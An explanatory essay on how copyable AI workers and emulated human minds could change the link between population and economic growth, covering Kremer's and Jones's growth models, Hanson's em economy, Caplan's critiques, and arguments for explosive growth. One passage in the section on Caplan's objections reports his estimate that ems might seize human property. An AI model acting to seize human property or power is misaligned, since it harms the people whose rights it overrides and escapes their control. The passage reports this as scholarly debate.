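# Copyable, fast-running AI workers and the link between labour supply and human population

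## Why economic growth has depended on the number of people

Every economy so far has drawn its labour from people, and each worker with a trade or a degree takes about two decades to raise and train. An artificial intelligence (AI) model needs its long and expensive training only once. After that it is a file that an operator can load onto more machines as soon as they are built. If such models, or computer emulations of human brains, could do most of the work that people do now, the supply of labour would grow as fast as industry could add computing hardware, and births would no longer limit it. Economists and AI researchers disagree about what would follow. Some think world output could grow ten times as fast as it does today. Others expect growth to stay much closer to today's rate, because some tasks would still need people or because factories and experiments take time.

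The dispute rests on a theory of growth that predates modern AI, in which the number of people matters for two reasons.

### Hands and minds

People bake bread, lay bricks and nurse patients, and they also work out better ways of doing these things. Extra workers raise output by replication. A second bakery with its own oven and baker doubles the bread, but each baker's output stays the same. Any number of bakers can use a better recipe at once without using it up, and economists call such goods nonrival. Ovens and bakers' hours are rival, because while one bakery is using them, no other can.

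The Stanford economist Charles Jones combines hands and minds in one line. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022) he writes total output as

Y = A^σ N

where N is the number of people, A is the stock of ideas and σ measures how strongly ideas raise output. Doubling N alone doubles Y. Doubling N and A together more than doubles it, which is what economists mean by increasing returns. Output per person is Y/N, or A^σ, so the hands cancel out and the whole stock of ideas remains. A larger population therefore makes its members richer only through the ideas they add. Where land is scarce, extra hands on their own make each person poorer.

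### A million years of population growth

If more people produce more ideas, larger populations should have seen faster technical progress. Economists' models already implied this, but economists mostly regarded the implication as a defect until *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) tested it against the longest record available.

He assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something however many others there are, so technology improves at a rate proportional to population. He also assumed that for most of history technology limited population, with better tools or crops feeding more people until income per head fell back to the level at which population held steady. Together these assumptions imply that a population twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms. This is much faster than exponential growth, in which the percentage stays the same.

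Kremer compiled his series from historians' and demographers' estimates and, for recent decades, United Nations yearbooks. Some of its rows:

| Start of period | World population (millions) | Growth per year (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003 |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056 |
| 1650 | 545 | 0.23 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0 |
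| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8 |

The size of the population strongly predicted how fast it grew, and Kremer found the same relation in three other sets of estimates. The early figures are crude, but the Stone Age growth rate was tiny whatever its exact value, and no plausible error would change the shape of the curve.

Kremer tested whether larger populations make more technological progress by comparing regions at the same date, since many things besides population have risen over the past million years. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island, nearly ending technological contact between them. In 1500, just after Columbus, the Old World had the most land and the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, with cities and elaborate calendars, followed by mainland Australia,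 whose people hunted and gathered. The Tasmanians had no boomerangs or means of making fire, and had lost the art of making bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If population size had no bearing on progress, the four regions that still had people would rank in the same order by technology as by land area one time in 24, or one time in 120 with Flinders Island included.

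Five regions are a small sample, and they differed in climate, crops and animals as well as in size, so ranking them cannot separate these causes. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) rely on the same family of models in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, but they acknowledge reasonable debate about how well the models fit the distant past and how far the data can be trusted. They also leave room for explanations that put institutions first. The theory does not imply that populous countries are rich. Kremer's example is Belgium, which has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but is richer because it can use what others have invented. When ideas spread between countries, the relevant population is that of all the connected countries combined.

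Until the twentieth century, more people meant more ideas, more ideas meant more food, and more food meant more people. Under Kremer's equation, population would have reached infinity at a finite date if this loop had continued. Instead, population growth peaked at about 2 percent a year in the 1960s and then fell. Kremer attributes the fall to rising income, since well-off parents have fewer children, rather than to war or plague. Better technology has since raised incomes rather than population. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI workers could restore the loop and make growth explosive, because an economy can expand this kind of labour by investing its output.

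### The Jones equation

In Kremer's simplest version, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people. The leading growth models of the early 1990s shared that feature. Double the number of researchers, and the economy grows twice as fast for ever. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrial countries contradicted this prediction, and he proposed a modified equation for the production of ideas:

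dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

The symbols have these meanings:

- A is the stock of ideas, which economists infer from productivity, and dA/dt is the amount added to it per year.
- R is research effort, the effective number of people looking for ideas.
- δ is a constant that sets how much a unit of effort finds.
- λ is the duplication parameter. At λ = 1, twice the researchers find twice as much. Below 1 they partly repeat one another's work, and at λ = 0.75 a doubling of researchers multiplies the flow of ideas by only 1.68.
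- β is idea difficulty. At β = 0, a given team adds the same percentage to the stock every year, however large the stock has become. Above 0, each further percentage point takes more effort than the last.

To find the long-run growth rate, divide both sides by A:

g = δ R^λ / A^β

Let research effort grow at a steady rate n. The growth rate g can stay constant only if the top and the bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. The top grows at λn and the bottom at βg. Setting them equal gives

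g = λn / β

The economy also tends towards this rate. If the stock of ideas grows faster than this, A^β rises faster than R^λ and growth slows; if it grows more slowly, growth picks up. The rate does not depend on the constant δ, so in this model better laboratories or better patent law can make a society permanently richer, but only continued growth in the number of minds can make it grow permanently faster.

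Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, put the growth of research effort at 4.2 percent a year and the growth that came from ideas at 1.61 percent, a ratio of 0.38. Jones's 2022 paper cites estimates of β ≈ 2 for λ = 3/4, which give a ratio λ/β of 0.375. With those values, the formula gives productivity growth of 0.375 × 4.2, or about 1.6 percent a year, so productivity doubles every 44 years. The close match is not a strong test, because both ratios draw on American productivity data. If research effort grew only as fast as a population expanding by 1 percent a year, productivity growth would drop to 0.375 percent a year and a doubling would take 185 years.

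A single jump in research effort has a different effect. If R rises a thousandfold and then keeps increasing at the same rate n as before, growth jumps at first but falls back to its old rate, because the easier discoveries are made early. The stock of ideas remains larger, and with λ/β = 0.375 it ends up about 13 times as large as it would otherwise have been. For AI workers, this means that the rate at which their number keeps growing matters separately from how many there are at the start.

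### How much harder ideas have become to find

The best-known attempt to measure β is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They define research productivity as the growth rate of some measure of progress, divided by the number of researchers working on it. Computer chips are their clearest case. The density of components on a chip kept doubling on schedule for decades, but maintaining that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, or more than 5 percent a year, according to a passage from the working paper quoted by True Economics (2017). Growth continued because research effort rose enough to offset the decline.

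A fixed number of researchers could produce accelerating progress only if every discovery made the next percentage gain easier. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses Jones's equation to model AI progress and states that, with R held fixed, growth speeds up only if the exponent on A is above 1, which requires β to be negative. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors the exponent is well below 1, so human research has needed ever more people to keep up a steady pace.

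Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* disputes this conclusion, and points out that the test assumes productivity growth equals research productivity times the number of researchers. The estimated size of the decline therefore depends on that equation and on how economists count researchers. The estimate of β also depends on the value of λ. Jones reports β ≈ 3 if λ is 1 and β ≈ 2 if λ is 3/4. The ratio λ/β changes little between these pairs, so the data constrain the ratio much more than either parameter alone.

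The estimates also fit poorly with Kremer's long history. In his generalised model, the population growth rate rises with population to the power 1 − sβ, where s is land's share of income. If land takes a third of income and β is 3, that power is zero, and population should have grown at a constant rate since the Stone Age. Kremer's fitted values for the power lie between 0.9 and 1.4. Adding capital to the model and cutting the land share to a tenth raises the predicted power to 0.7, which is closer. Ideas may have been easier to find for most of history than they are now, or one equation may be too crude to cover both the spread of farming and a modern chip plant. Either way, a β measured on twentieth-century research can't be applied to very different conditions with much confidence.

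### Two percent a year, and what lies behind it

American growth has held steady at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, according to Jones (2026) in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) argues that growth in the worldwide number of people searching for ideas determines growth in living standards in the long run, and that other forces have lifted American growth above this steady-state rate for decades. In a related review article, excerpted by the blogger himaginary (2021) in *経済成長の過去と未来*, Jones attributes only around 20 percent of American growth since 1950 to population growth. The rest came from more schooling, a better match of people to jobs, and a rising share of the world's people doing research.

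None of these other sources can last indefinitely, since a society cannot send more than all of its people to university or into laboratories. But they show that births and growth are only loosely linked over a lifetime, even if the link is tight in the very long run. Growth in the equation depends on research effort, and for three generations most of the increase in that effort came from using existing people differently. Copies of an AI model would be another source of R, provided they could do all of a researcher's job and not just the parts that suit a computer.

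Meanwhile, birth rates in many countries have fallen below the slightly more than two children per woman needed to keep a population steady. In the 2019 United Nations figures that Jones uses in *The End of Economic Growth?*, the rate was 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China and in the high-income countries as a group, 1.4 in Japan, and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. Most growth models assume that the population grows or stays constant, and Jones asked what happens in those models when it shrinks.

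A constant population is much less troubling than a shrinking one. With research effort R fixed, λ = 3/4 and β = 2, an economy that starts at 1 percent growth doubles its stock of ideas in 150 years and doubles it again over the next 600. Progress slows but has no upper limit. If research effort instead falls by a fixed percentage every year, the total of future ideas is finite. In what Jones calls the Empty Planet result, living standards then level off while the population shrinks towards zero. If population falls by 1 percent a year and growth starts at 1 percent, income per person never rises more than 60 to 90 percent above today's level. Even on the older assumption that ideas get no harder to find (β = 0), it stops at 2.7 times today's level. Jones presents this as a possibility that deserves study, not as a forecast, since birth rates may recover. A workforce of copyable minds would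 also change this path more than it would change the others.

### Copying, thinking speed and working hours

AI workers could add to the supply of labour because operators can copy them, they may think faster than people, and they don't need sleep or weekends off.

A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training has fixed. To copy the model, a computer sends the file of weights to another machine, which loads them into the memory of its processors. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each fills a terabyte, which a connection that carries 100 gigabits a second can transfer in 80 seconds. The original is unchanged, and the new machine has everything the model learned in training.

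Economists call an AI model's weights nonrival because any number of people can use them at once, as they can a recipe. Running the weights takes electricity and processor time, and processor time is rival because an hour spent on one job can't be spent on another. Copying an AI worker therefore avoids the two decades of upbringing and training a human worker needs, but running each copy still costs money for hardware and electricity.

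Several copies of an AI worker, each a running session with its own task, can share a machine. Operators usually serve many sessions from one loaded set of weights. The processor fetches the weights from memory once and applies them to a whole batch of sessions, each of which keeps a separate working memory of its task so far. Sharing lowers the cost of each copy until the memory is full or the arithmetic units are fully busy. Beyond that point, another copy slows the rest down or waits its turn, so a larger workforce requires more machines.

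Serial speed is how fast one copy gets through steps that must be done in order, as in a proof where each line depends on the one before. More copies do not speed up those steps. A machine that never stops also works 4.4 times as many hours as a full-time employee, who works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year.

Suppose a firm runs 1,000 copies of an AI worker day and night, each as able as a trained employee and twice as fast. If the work divides cleanly, they do as much as 8,760 full-time people. They could finish a thousand separate jobs, each of which would take a person a year, in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. A single year-long job whose steps must be done in order would take just as long, because only one copy could work on it at a time.

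The difference between adding copies and speeding them up also matters for research. Extra copies enter the Jones equation through R, where λ discounts them, and whether λ is higher or lower for AI agents than for human scientists is a separate empirical question. Faster thinking avoids that discount to the extent that research time is spent thinking. If every step of research, including experiments, ran twice as fast, ideas would arrive twice as fast whatever the value of λ. The real gain would be smaller because faster thinking does not speed up experiments or deliveries. Working around the clock also gets research done sooner, but this gain happens only once, because no machine can run for more than 24 hours a day. It therefore does not permanently raise n, the growth rate of research effort. Copying can keep adding to n as long as the stock of hardware, or the number of copies each chip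 can run, continues to grow.

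## An economy of emulated human minds, the argument's original form

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, worked out what copyable workers would do to wages and growth decades before AI models could do much paid work. He assumed that the first such workers would be whole-brain emulations, or ems. An em is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and work as that person would. It would start with everything that person knew, so an em of a lawyer would need no legal training. Since 1994 Hanson has argued that wages in such an economy would fall towards the cost of running a copy, while total wealth would rise.

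### Copying one willing lawyer

People may learn to copy a mind before they understand how one works. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, imagines that scientists discover how small units of the brain, such as cells or synapses, respond to signals from their neighbours. They then take one brain apart, record the state and connections of every unit, and run the whole model on a computer. Similarly, programmers who move a program to a new kind of machine need to know the program's language, but not how the program works.

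Even with crude eyes and fingers, an emulated mind could earn money by writing novels or doing mathematics. Factories could build more hardware, and technicians could load the same mind onto each new machine.

Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who has become an em and neither likes nor dislikes the idea of more people like herself. Someone offers to pay for a copy. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which depends on whether a contract lawyer's wages cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy could even borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan from its earnings. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, so she stops only when the extra lawyers have pushed the wage down to the lowest income she would accept.

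Wages would fall even if most ems turned such offers down, because a few willing ones could fill the whole profession through copying. Many of the original lawyers would lose their jobs even as the number of lawyers rose, and a large share of the new ones would be copies of the same woman. In trades where no em had experience, a willing em could borrow money, learn the trade and then copy itself.

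Hanson expected the change to take time. Workers learn most jobs by watching colleagues, and the first ems would lack good bodies, so janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers. Copies of one person would also tend to think alike, which would be a handicap in creative work. But in the long run, copying would select for capable people who value life even when it is hard and who will work for little. Lenders would speed up this selection by looking for such people, who would be the most likely to repay.

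Total wealth can rise while wages fall because the extra workers increase total output. Someone who owned land, or shares in firms that lend to ems, could gain more from those assets than they lost in wages. Hanson therefore advised people to diversify their savings, and governments to tax ems instead of banning them. But he also expected most wealth before the change to consist of people's ability to work, which would lose its value. People with no other assets would depend on the tax or on charity.

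### How growth rises from 4 to 45 percent

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson puts the argument into a standard growth model. It covers any machine that can do a person's whole job, and an em is one example. Output is

Y = A L^p K^q M^r

with these symbols:

- Y is total output and A is the general level of technology.
- L is labour, the sum of human workers (H) and machines that can take a person's place (U).
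- M is ordinary computers, which help workers without replacing them.
- K is all other capital, such as factories, roads and people's schooling.
- p, q and r set how much each input matters. Hanson uses 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02, so 1 percent more labour raises output by about 0.25 percent.

The exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input multiplies output by only 1.7. Hanson chose weak returns like these to avoid building runaway growth into the model. He also simplifies by assuming that firms can instantly turn output into any kind of capital and that nothing wears out. In the model, competition sets the wage at what one more worker adds to output, and interest rates stay constant while growth is steady. Hanson takes three trends as given: the human population grows by 1.5 percent a year, technology improves by 1 percent a year, and the price of computers halves every two years, a continuous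 decline of 34.7 percent a year.

As long as intelligent machines cost too much, nobody builds them, and U is zero. Computers make people more productive, and wages rise with output per person. Other capital grows at the same rate as output, g. Ordinary computers multiply faster, at g plus 34.7 percent, because firms spend a steady share of output on them and each one keeps getting cheaper. Adding up the contributions of technology, people, other capital and computers gives, in percent a year,

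g = 1 + (0.25 × 1.5) + 0.5g + 0.02(g + 34.7)

The solution is g = 4.3 percent, so output doubles every 16 years.

When computers become cheap enough, firms start to build machine workers. These soon outnumber people, and labour as a whole grows as computers do, at g plus 34.7 percent. Its exponent of 0.25 joins the 0.02 for ordinary computers, and the equation becomes

g = 1 + 0.5g + 0.27(g + 34.7)

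Now g is 45 percent, and output doubles every 18 months.

Firms keep adding machine workers as long as each one brings in more than it costs, so competition pushes the wage down to the cost of the machine. Wages then halve every two years, along with the price of computers. The number of machine workers grows by about 80 percent a year, as fast as labour demand requires, and output per worker shrinks. Human wages could fall below what a person needs to live on, but people's incomes could still rise quickly if they kept a constant share of the capital.

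Most of the jump in growth comes from the falling price of hardware. If computer prices stayed constant, the same equations would give growth of 2.9 percent before the change and 4.3 percent after it, so being able to build workers in a factory would add only about 1.4 percentage points.

Other assumptions produce a larger effect. Raising the three exponents by a fifth, while slowing technical progress to keep today's growth rate the same, cuts the new doubling time to less than six months. Hanson also tried a version in which technology and computers improve with use. If machines take over enough work to lower the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241, the doubling time falls from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24 the model has no steady growth rate, and growth keeps accelerating. Because the results are so sensitive to small changes, the model is a better guide to the direction of the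 effect than to its size.

Hanson's fuller version allows for automation arriving job by job, as it does in practice. He ranks jobs by how large an advantage people have over computers, and computers take the jobs where that advantage is smallest. Doing one job better also raises the value of doing the others well. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson gives the example of the car industry, where machine assembly raised the pay of designers and machinists but lowered that of saddle makers and stable hands. As long as people hold most jobs, they gain more from working alongside machines than they lose to them. That can change quickly. If people's advantage is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as at the 25th, computers could go from doing a quarter of all job types to three quarters in four years, provided output per person grew by 22 percent a year.

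### What an em would earn

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, applies the same economics to a whole society of ems. While he was writing the book he gave a wage formula in an interview, io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* The wage for each type of job would fall to the sum of three things:

- the cost of renting and running enough hardware for one em;
- the cost of training an em for the job, divided by the number of trained copies;
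- whatever extra pay it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job.

Suppose it costs $10 million to train an excellent tax adviser. Ten copies would each have to earn back $1 million, but a million copies would each have to earn back only $10. Skilled labour would therefore be expensive only in jobs that need few workers. In a passage from the book quoted on the website Econlib by Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, Hanson writes that firms would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors. Employers today economise on lawyers because they cost more than janitors, but ems of both kinds would cost about the same.

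Hanson expects wages to settle within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities, once technicians have scanned 1,000 people and found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. He calls such wages "Malthusian", after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population growth keeps wages near subsistence. For an em, subsistence means electricity, cooling and processor time. A poor em needn't be hungry or in pain, and it could spend its free time in a luxurious virtual world. According to *The Age of Em* (2016), a review of the book on the blog Bayesian Investor, Hanson hints that wages would be 50 percent above subsistence rather than 1 percent. A factor of four would allow for much more than that. The formula predicts low wages with some confidence, but not how much an em would have left after paying for its hardware.

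Most ems would not live long. An em that works eight hours and rests sixteen occupies hardware all day, while a copy that works the same eight hours and then ends uses a third as much hardware per hour of work. Hanson calls such a copy a "spur" and expects spurs to do most of the work, many of them on tasks that take them about an hour. In the book he puts the saving at a factor of two or three, because even ems that keep running would work perhaps twelve hours of each day as they experience it. Whatever a spur learned is lost when it ends. Some spurs would instead retire to a very slow life of leisure, which would use little hardware.

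### How fast ems would think

Hanson assumes that the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, for speeds from about a millionth to a million times that of a human. An em that thinks twice as fast needs twice as much hardware but finishes in half the time, so an hour of work as the em experiences it costs the same at either speed.

He expects a typical speed of about 1,000 times human. He reasons that minds become inflexible with experience, so an em has a useful career of at most a few centuries of its own time, and that employers would want a career to fit within the time the economy takes to double. At 1,000 times human speed, an em experiences 83 years in one calendar month. Communication delays discourage much higher speeds. Light takes a tenth of a millisecond to travel 15 kilometres and back, which would feel like a tenth of a second to an em at this speed. Ems more than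 15 kilometres apart would notice a lag in conversation.

Hanson calls it a myth that fast thinking would greatly raise the economy's growth rate. His cost rule supports him on the quantity of work, since the same hardware does as much thinking whether it runs a thousand ems at human speed or one em a thousand times as fast. The rule does not cover serial work, which the fast em would finish sooner.

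### A doubling every month

For the rest of the book Hanson settles on an economy that doubles every month, which would multiply output about 4,000 times in a year. He expects faster growth than today's because competition would be fiercer, computers would be a larger part of the economy, and factories could make workers as fast as they make other equipment. The growth model already includes the last two factors and still gives a doubling time of 18 months with Hanson's cautious numbers, so the one-month figure needs other support.

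Hanson's growth forecast rests partly on estimates of how fast factories could reproduce themselves and partly on history. His *IEEE Spectrum* essay divides the past into eras of steady growth. The population of hunter-gatherers doubled about every 250,000 years, that of farmers about every 900 years, and industrial output about every 15 years. Each era therefore grew some 60 to 250 times as fast as the one before. If another jump of this size lies ahead, he writes, the economy would double every week to every month. His own figures give a slower range, from three weeks (15 years divided by 250) to three months (15 years divided by 60).

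Two past jumps are little evidence for the size of a third, and Hanson himself calls them a weak clue. Growth within each era may also not have been steady. In Kremer's population figures, the growth rate rose about twelvefold between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and another fourfold by 1650, all before the Industrial Revolution. That looks more like continuous acceleration than steady growth between two jumps, and it gives no reason to expect the next doubling time to be a month.

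### Caplan's objections

Caplan had accepted Hanson's view of wages five years before the book came out. In a post on Econlib (2011) he summed up their agreement as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". The economist Julian Simon argued that a growing population makes people richer. Caplan meant that intelligent machines would earn only enough to subsist, while people would live well on the land, capital and machines they owned.

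In his Econlib review of the book, he calls the forecast that the economy would double every month Hanson's "single craziest claim" and says he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate. He argues that hundreds of bottlenecks would slow an em economy. Zoning rules alone could slow it, and natural resources and good locations would also be scarce. People working at their usual speed would have to do any essential job that ems did badly.

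Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He writes that someone could have made the same argument before farming or before industry, and that obstacles did delay both, but people eventually overcame them. A city or nation that overcame the obstacles first might quickly dominate the world, which would give it a strong reason to try. This is a good answer to the claim that faster growth is impossible. It is a weaker defence of the one-month figure, which requires every bottleneck to be removed. The growth model assumes there are none by letting firms build and use new capital instantly.

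Caplan also doubts that ems would behave like ordinary people. He thinks employers would copy the most "robot-like" workers they could find, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life, and threaten them with pain to make them work harder. Hanson replies that pain motivates people only in routine physical work, and that the most productive people today are neither docile nor frightened. He adds that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between 1820 and 1850 and were still recognisably human.

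Caplan and Hanson tried to settle the matter by checking five random pages from the book's chapters on economics, organisation and sociology, which Caplan drew. In *Hanson's Predictions*, on Bet On It, Caplan judged Hanson about 80 percent wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson set aside four of the 23 quotations as misreadings or quibbles and counted 12 disagreements among the other 19, or 63 percent. Six of those 12 came from Caplan's belief that ems would be robot-like. The test measured only how far two economists agree, so it is weak evidence about the future. It does show that much of the book depends on which people are copied. The wage formula depends on this much less, because a docile em needs the same hardware as a rebellious one, and its willingness to work for less would push wages closer to the cost of that hardware.

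Another objection to the claim that people would do well as owners is that ems might seize their property. Ems would experience thousands of years in one human year. Caplan calculates that if each generation of ems had even a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, the chance over that year would be around 40 percent. Hanson answers that he offered only a "reasonable hope" that people would become the comfortable retirees of the new economy, and that he can say little about what would happen after the em era, which he expects to last a year or two. So the prediction that people would grow rich holds only while ems respect their property rights, and Hanson does not claim to know how long that would be.

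### Consent

In 1998, Joe Jenkins pointed out on a mailing list that many people would hate the idea of being one of a thousand copies. He admitted that one willing participant would be enough to start, but asked whether anyone could find a person willing to undergo constant torture, and whether the world would tolerate soaring suicide rates. Hanson (1998), in *Re: Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, replied that governments might well step in, and that the first task was to work out what would happen if they did not. He added that his results did not depend on whether the machines were slaves.

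If one able person in a billion agrees, that person can be copied any number of times, so other people's refusals don't limit the number of workers. Hanson also argued in 1994 that enforcing a ban would require a world government or strong treaties, since otherwise some country would go ahead.

One consenting person is enough for a very large workforce, but not necessarily enough to bring wages down to the cost of hardware. Hanson's formula requires two productive ems who compete for the same job, and in a footnote to the 1994 essay he specifies enough willing ems that they can't conspire to keep their wages high. If only one person's copies could do a certain job, they could agree to limit their numbers and charge more, as the owner of a unique piece of software can. Copies of the same person might be good at keeping such agreements. Hanson expects them to trust one another more than family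 members do today. He also suggested in 1994 that people who work well together could have themselves copied as a team, an idea that Carl Shulman later developed for copies with shared aims.

### Whether emulation would come first

The scenario assumes that ems arrive before anyone builds equally capable AI by other means. Hanson based this on his own years as an AI researcher and on conversations with other veterans of the field. When he asked them how far their specialities had come in twenty years, they typically answered 5 to 10 percent of the way to human ability. At that pace, the rest would take two to four centuries. In *The Age of Em* he therefore expects other AI to be less than halfway to human level when the first ems appear.

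Tom West, a reader who commented on Caplan's review, could not imagine anyone emulating a whole brain without learning far more about how its parts work. He objected that people who knew that much could alter the minds they copied. Hanson answered that nobody knows of a part responsible for self-awareness that one could remove without breaking the rest.

Events have so far gone against Hanson's ordering. Companies now sell trained AI models that write, program and answer customers, while emulation is still a small research field. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it. They distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the internal processes that cause a brain's behaviour, from a simulation, which only has to match the behaviour. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the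 writer's style, but it would probably make something up if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary.

An emulation needs a map of the brain's wiring, recordings of its activity and a computer model that fits both. Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of several adult fruit fly brains. They have also imaged whole brains of larval zebrafish, though they are still correcting the maps. Mapping costs have dropped from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm mapped to about $100 for recent zebrafish. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, so even at $100 each the map would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammals' neurons are larger and harder to trace. Recording is further behind. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method has yet captured every electrical spike from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Large computer clusters have run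 networks that approach the size of a human brain, but with simplified neurons and without the data needed to model a particular person.

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Andregg (2026) writes in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* that the company combined a published map of a fly's brain with a simple model of how neurons fire, and used the result to steer a simulated body. He gives a behavioural accuracy of 91 percent, which is the company's own figure. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the model has over 125,000 neurons and that Eon plans to emulate a mouse, which has 70 million, within two years. Matching a fly's behaviour would not be enough by Zanichelli and colleagues' definition, which requires the model to produce that behaviour in the same way as the fly's brain does. Google researchers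 who helped map the brain of a male fruit fly write in Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* that modelling the human brain "remains out of reach".

### From emulated minds to trained models

Much of Hanson's economic argument does not depend on the workers being emulated human brains. The developer of a trained model can also spread the cost of training over every copy. A session that an operator opens for one task and then closes resembles a spur, and what it learned is likewise lost unless someone saves it. If at least two developers offered models of similar quality, competition would push the price of a model's work towards the cost of running it. A developer without rivals could charge more, as could the only em in its trade.

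*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, from the research institute Epoch AI, applies the argument about wages to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human work. It emphasises physical capital. If the number of AI workers grows much faster than the stock of railways, buildings and machinery, each extra worker has less to work with and adds less to output, so wages fall for people too. In Hanson's model, by contrast, wages fall as computers get cheaper. Both mechanisms require AI that can substitute for people across most of the economy.

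Other parts of the argument apply only to ems. A company can copy a model without a volunteer, and developers shape a model's behaviour through training instead of searching for people who will accept a hard life. Models' abilities can also change much faster. Hanson assumes ems would stay close to human because nobody would understand brains well enough to redesign them, whereas developers release better models every few months.

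Ems and trained models differ most in their range of skills. In his *IEEE Spectrum* essay, Hanson pictures human jobs as a landscape and machines as a rising sea that floods the jobs where people have the smallest advantage. An em can do roughly what a person can do in every job, so for ems most of the landscape is a plateau, and a small fall in the price of hardware would let them take over nearly all jobs at once. Trained models have less even skills. A model may write good software and still fail at a task that a new employee would pick up in a week, so models take over some jobs early while people keep others for years. People in the remaining jobs can earn more in the meantime, as the car designers did.

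Hanson's growth model gives a rough idea of how much those remaining jobs would matter. If human labour has an exponent of 0.05 instead of zero, output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18, and human wages rise with the economy instead of collapsing. Growth stays that fast because the equation assumes that more of one input can always make up for a shortage of another, at a fixed ratio between percentage changes. In practice, a hospital with only one nurse could not make up for the shortage by adding em surgeons.

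## The case that copied AI workers would make growth explosive

In Hanson's model, the growth rate rose tenfold once firms could build workers in factories. Later writers reached similar conclusions about trained AI models. Several ask whether AI could bring explosive growth, which they define as world output growing by more than 30 percent a year. At that rate, output would double in under three years, compared with about 23 years at today's rate of 3 percent.

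The argument starts from a difference between labour and the other things businesses need. If companies want more machines, buildings or power stations, they can pay other companies to make them. A company can also pay for more workers, but it mostly hires them away from other employers, and no amount of spending will add a million trained adults to the world next year. AI that could do a person's whole job would remove this difference, because companies could get more labour by buying chips and electricity.

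### Why growth stopped accelerating

Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), calls an input accumulable if higher output leads to more of it. Machines are accumulable because economies reinvest part of their output in them. Labour was accumulable too until birth rates in developed countries began to fall, which Davidson dates to about 1880. Since then, only machines have been accumulable, and machines alone can't make growth accelerate. In Davidson's example, a world that keeps producing laptops becomes more productive at first, but eventually has nobody left to use another one.

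He then supposes that Google announces robots that can do any job a person can do, for less money. Total labour is now people plus robots, and the economy can use its output to build more robots, as it once used food to support more people. This restarts the loop in Kremer's model.

History supports this argument only if falling birth rates ended the acceleration of growth. If growth levelled off because ideas became harder to find, AI workers might not restart the acceleration. Davidson compared the two explanations in several growth models, in which growth would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century if population had still risen with output, even though ideas were getting harder to find. He thinks it about 75 percent likely that population growth ultimately explains the steady growth of recent times. But this evidence comes from the models themselves, and Davidson accepts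 that good data for choosing between growth models are scarce.

### Copying the most capable workers

In *The Duplicator*, Holden Karnofsky makes the same argument without AI. He imagines the machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that instantly copies a person, with all their adult skills and memories. In his example, 100 people produce 100 units of goods in a year, and each extra copy takes ten units to make. The 100 people also have five ideas that year, which raise everyone's productivity by 5 percent. If every 100 people keep having five ideas a year, output grows by 15.5 percent in the first year, 38 percent in the tenth and 146 percent in the fifteenth. Karnofsky thinks a real economy with such a machine could double every year or even every month. His example shows how the loop works but not how fast it would run, because it leaves out machinery and assumes that ideas never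 get harder to find.

Copying could also raise the quality of work. Karnofsky points out that large organisations build their schedules around a few people whom nobody can replace. Copies of Jennifer Doudna, the biologist who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing tool CRISPR, could run all the experiments she has no time for. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, he extends this to people who exist as software. Such a person could make hundreds of copies to try different approaches to a problem, then keep and copy the most successful one. Erdil and Besiroglu see the same advantage in AI. Employers today hire people with a wide range of abilities, but they could instead copy just the best AI system available.

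Digital people would have no bodies, but Karnofsky considers this a minor problem because he thinks they could still do everything needed to produce more computers and therefore more of themselves. The case for explosive growth depends heavily on that claim. Computers require mines, factories and power stations, so digital people would need either capable robots or many human workers.

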